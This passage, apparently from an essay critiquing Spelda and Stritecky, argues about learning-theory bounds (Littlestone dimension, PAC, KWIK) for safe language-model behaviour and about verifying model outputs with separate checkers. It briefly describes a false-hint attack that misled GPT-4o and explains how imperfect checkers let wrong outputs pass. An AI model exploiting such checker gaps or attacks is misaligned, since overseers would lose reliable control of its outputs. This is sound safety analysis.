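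A proof that some classes are hard doesn't show that the class of safe responses is one of them. The dimension for the dial is easy to calculate and equals 9, and for any finite class H the dimension is at most log₂ |H|. The dimension also describes an ideal learner facing the worst sequence of inputs. Language models do not run that learner, and testers can estimate a model's actual error rate on typical requests without knowing the dimension.

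Spelda and Stritecky support their argument with six prompts to four models. For one question, they treat a 13-token sentence as the safe response and set the mistake bound at 13, because a path through the tree would have 13 steps. But a complete tree of depth 13 needs 2^13 = 8,192 hypotheses, one for each path, and a class that contains a single known response has a Littlestone dimension of zero. When they attached the paper containing the sentence, the models reproduced it. This shows that a model can copy from a document, but it is little evidence of how many mistakes the model would make without one.

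Attackers don't need to know the dimension either, since one successful prompt is enough. In the last of the six examples, a false hint made GPT-4o give the wrong answer, and Spelda and Stritecky accept that such attacks remain possible. They are right that nobody can currently state a mistake bound for a language model's safe behaviour. The more basic reason is that nobody can write down a suitable hypothesis class and show that it contains the true rule.

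### What would turn the replies into bounds

Defenders of deep learning can fairly reply that worst-case theory has long underestimated how well deep networks perform. Networks that could fit any labelling often still do well on new data, so the networks in the version space that make absurd predictions seem to matter little in practice.

Theory can take account of this by charging for the network that training finds instead of for the whole class. Suppose the designers choose a code for describing networks before they see the data. In the PAC proof, they give each network with a description of L bits a share 2^(−L) of the failure allowance δ. If training finds such a network and it fits all m i.i.d. examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most

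(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For a million bits, a billion examples and δ = 5%, the bound is about 0.07%. That is low given how many networks a million bits can describe, but it still allows almost 700 mistakes in a million decisions, and it holds only for inputs like those in training. A guarantee of zero mistakes would require a proof that the network is right on every input it answers. That proof would have to assume that the true rule has no spikes where the network has no data.

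Pretraining could supply such an assumption by narrowing the class. If pretraining left only 1,000 plausible rules for a new task, and one of them was true, enumeration would abstain at most 999 times. More realistically, engineers might keep a pretrained network such as ViT-B/16 fixed and train only a final linear layer on the 768 features it computes from an image. If the right answer were an exact linear function of those features, a KWIK learner would abstain at most 768 times.

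Arnold tested networks with this design, but a KWIK learner could have abstained on all of the first 300 examples, since there were more than 300 features. With noisy labels and ε = 0.1, the d³/ε⁴ in Li and colleagues' bound is about 4.5 trillion. The designers would also have to prove that the linear rule is exact. If it is only approximately right, the agnostic results apply, and the number of queries may grow exponentially with the number of features.

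The most promising reply is to check the network's output with a separate program, which is possible for some tasks, rather than prove anything about the network itself. A proof checker, for example, accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms by a fixed rule. Even if 99% of the network's attempts are wrong, the checker rejects those and the system abstains. This works from the first round, even with adversarial inputs, and does not require realizability.

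The guarantee comes from the checker, so the checker must be correct, and the formal statement it checks must express what people meant. A proof that a controller never turns the dial above 300 is no protection if the danger begins at 250. The number of abstentions has no limit, because the network may never find a proof. A KWIK bound would also require showing that the network finds a proof for all but a fixed number of problems.

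Less exact checkers, such as a set of tests for a computer program, give much less protection when a network can keep trying. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is correct, and the checker accepts every correct proposal and one in 1,000 incorrect ones. About 91% of the proposals that pass will be wrong.
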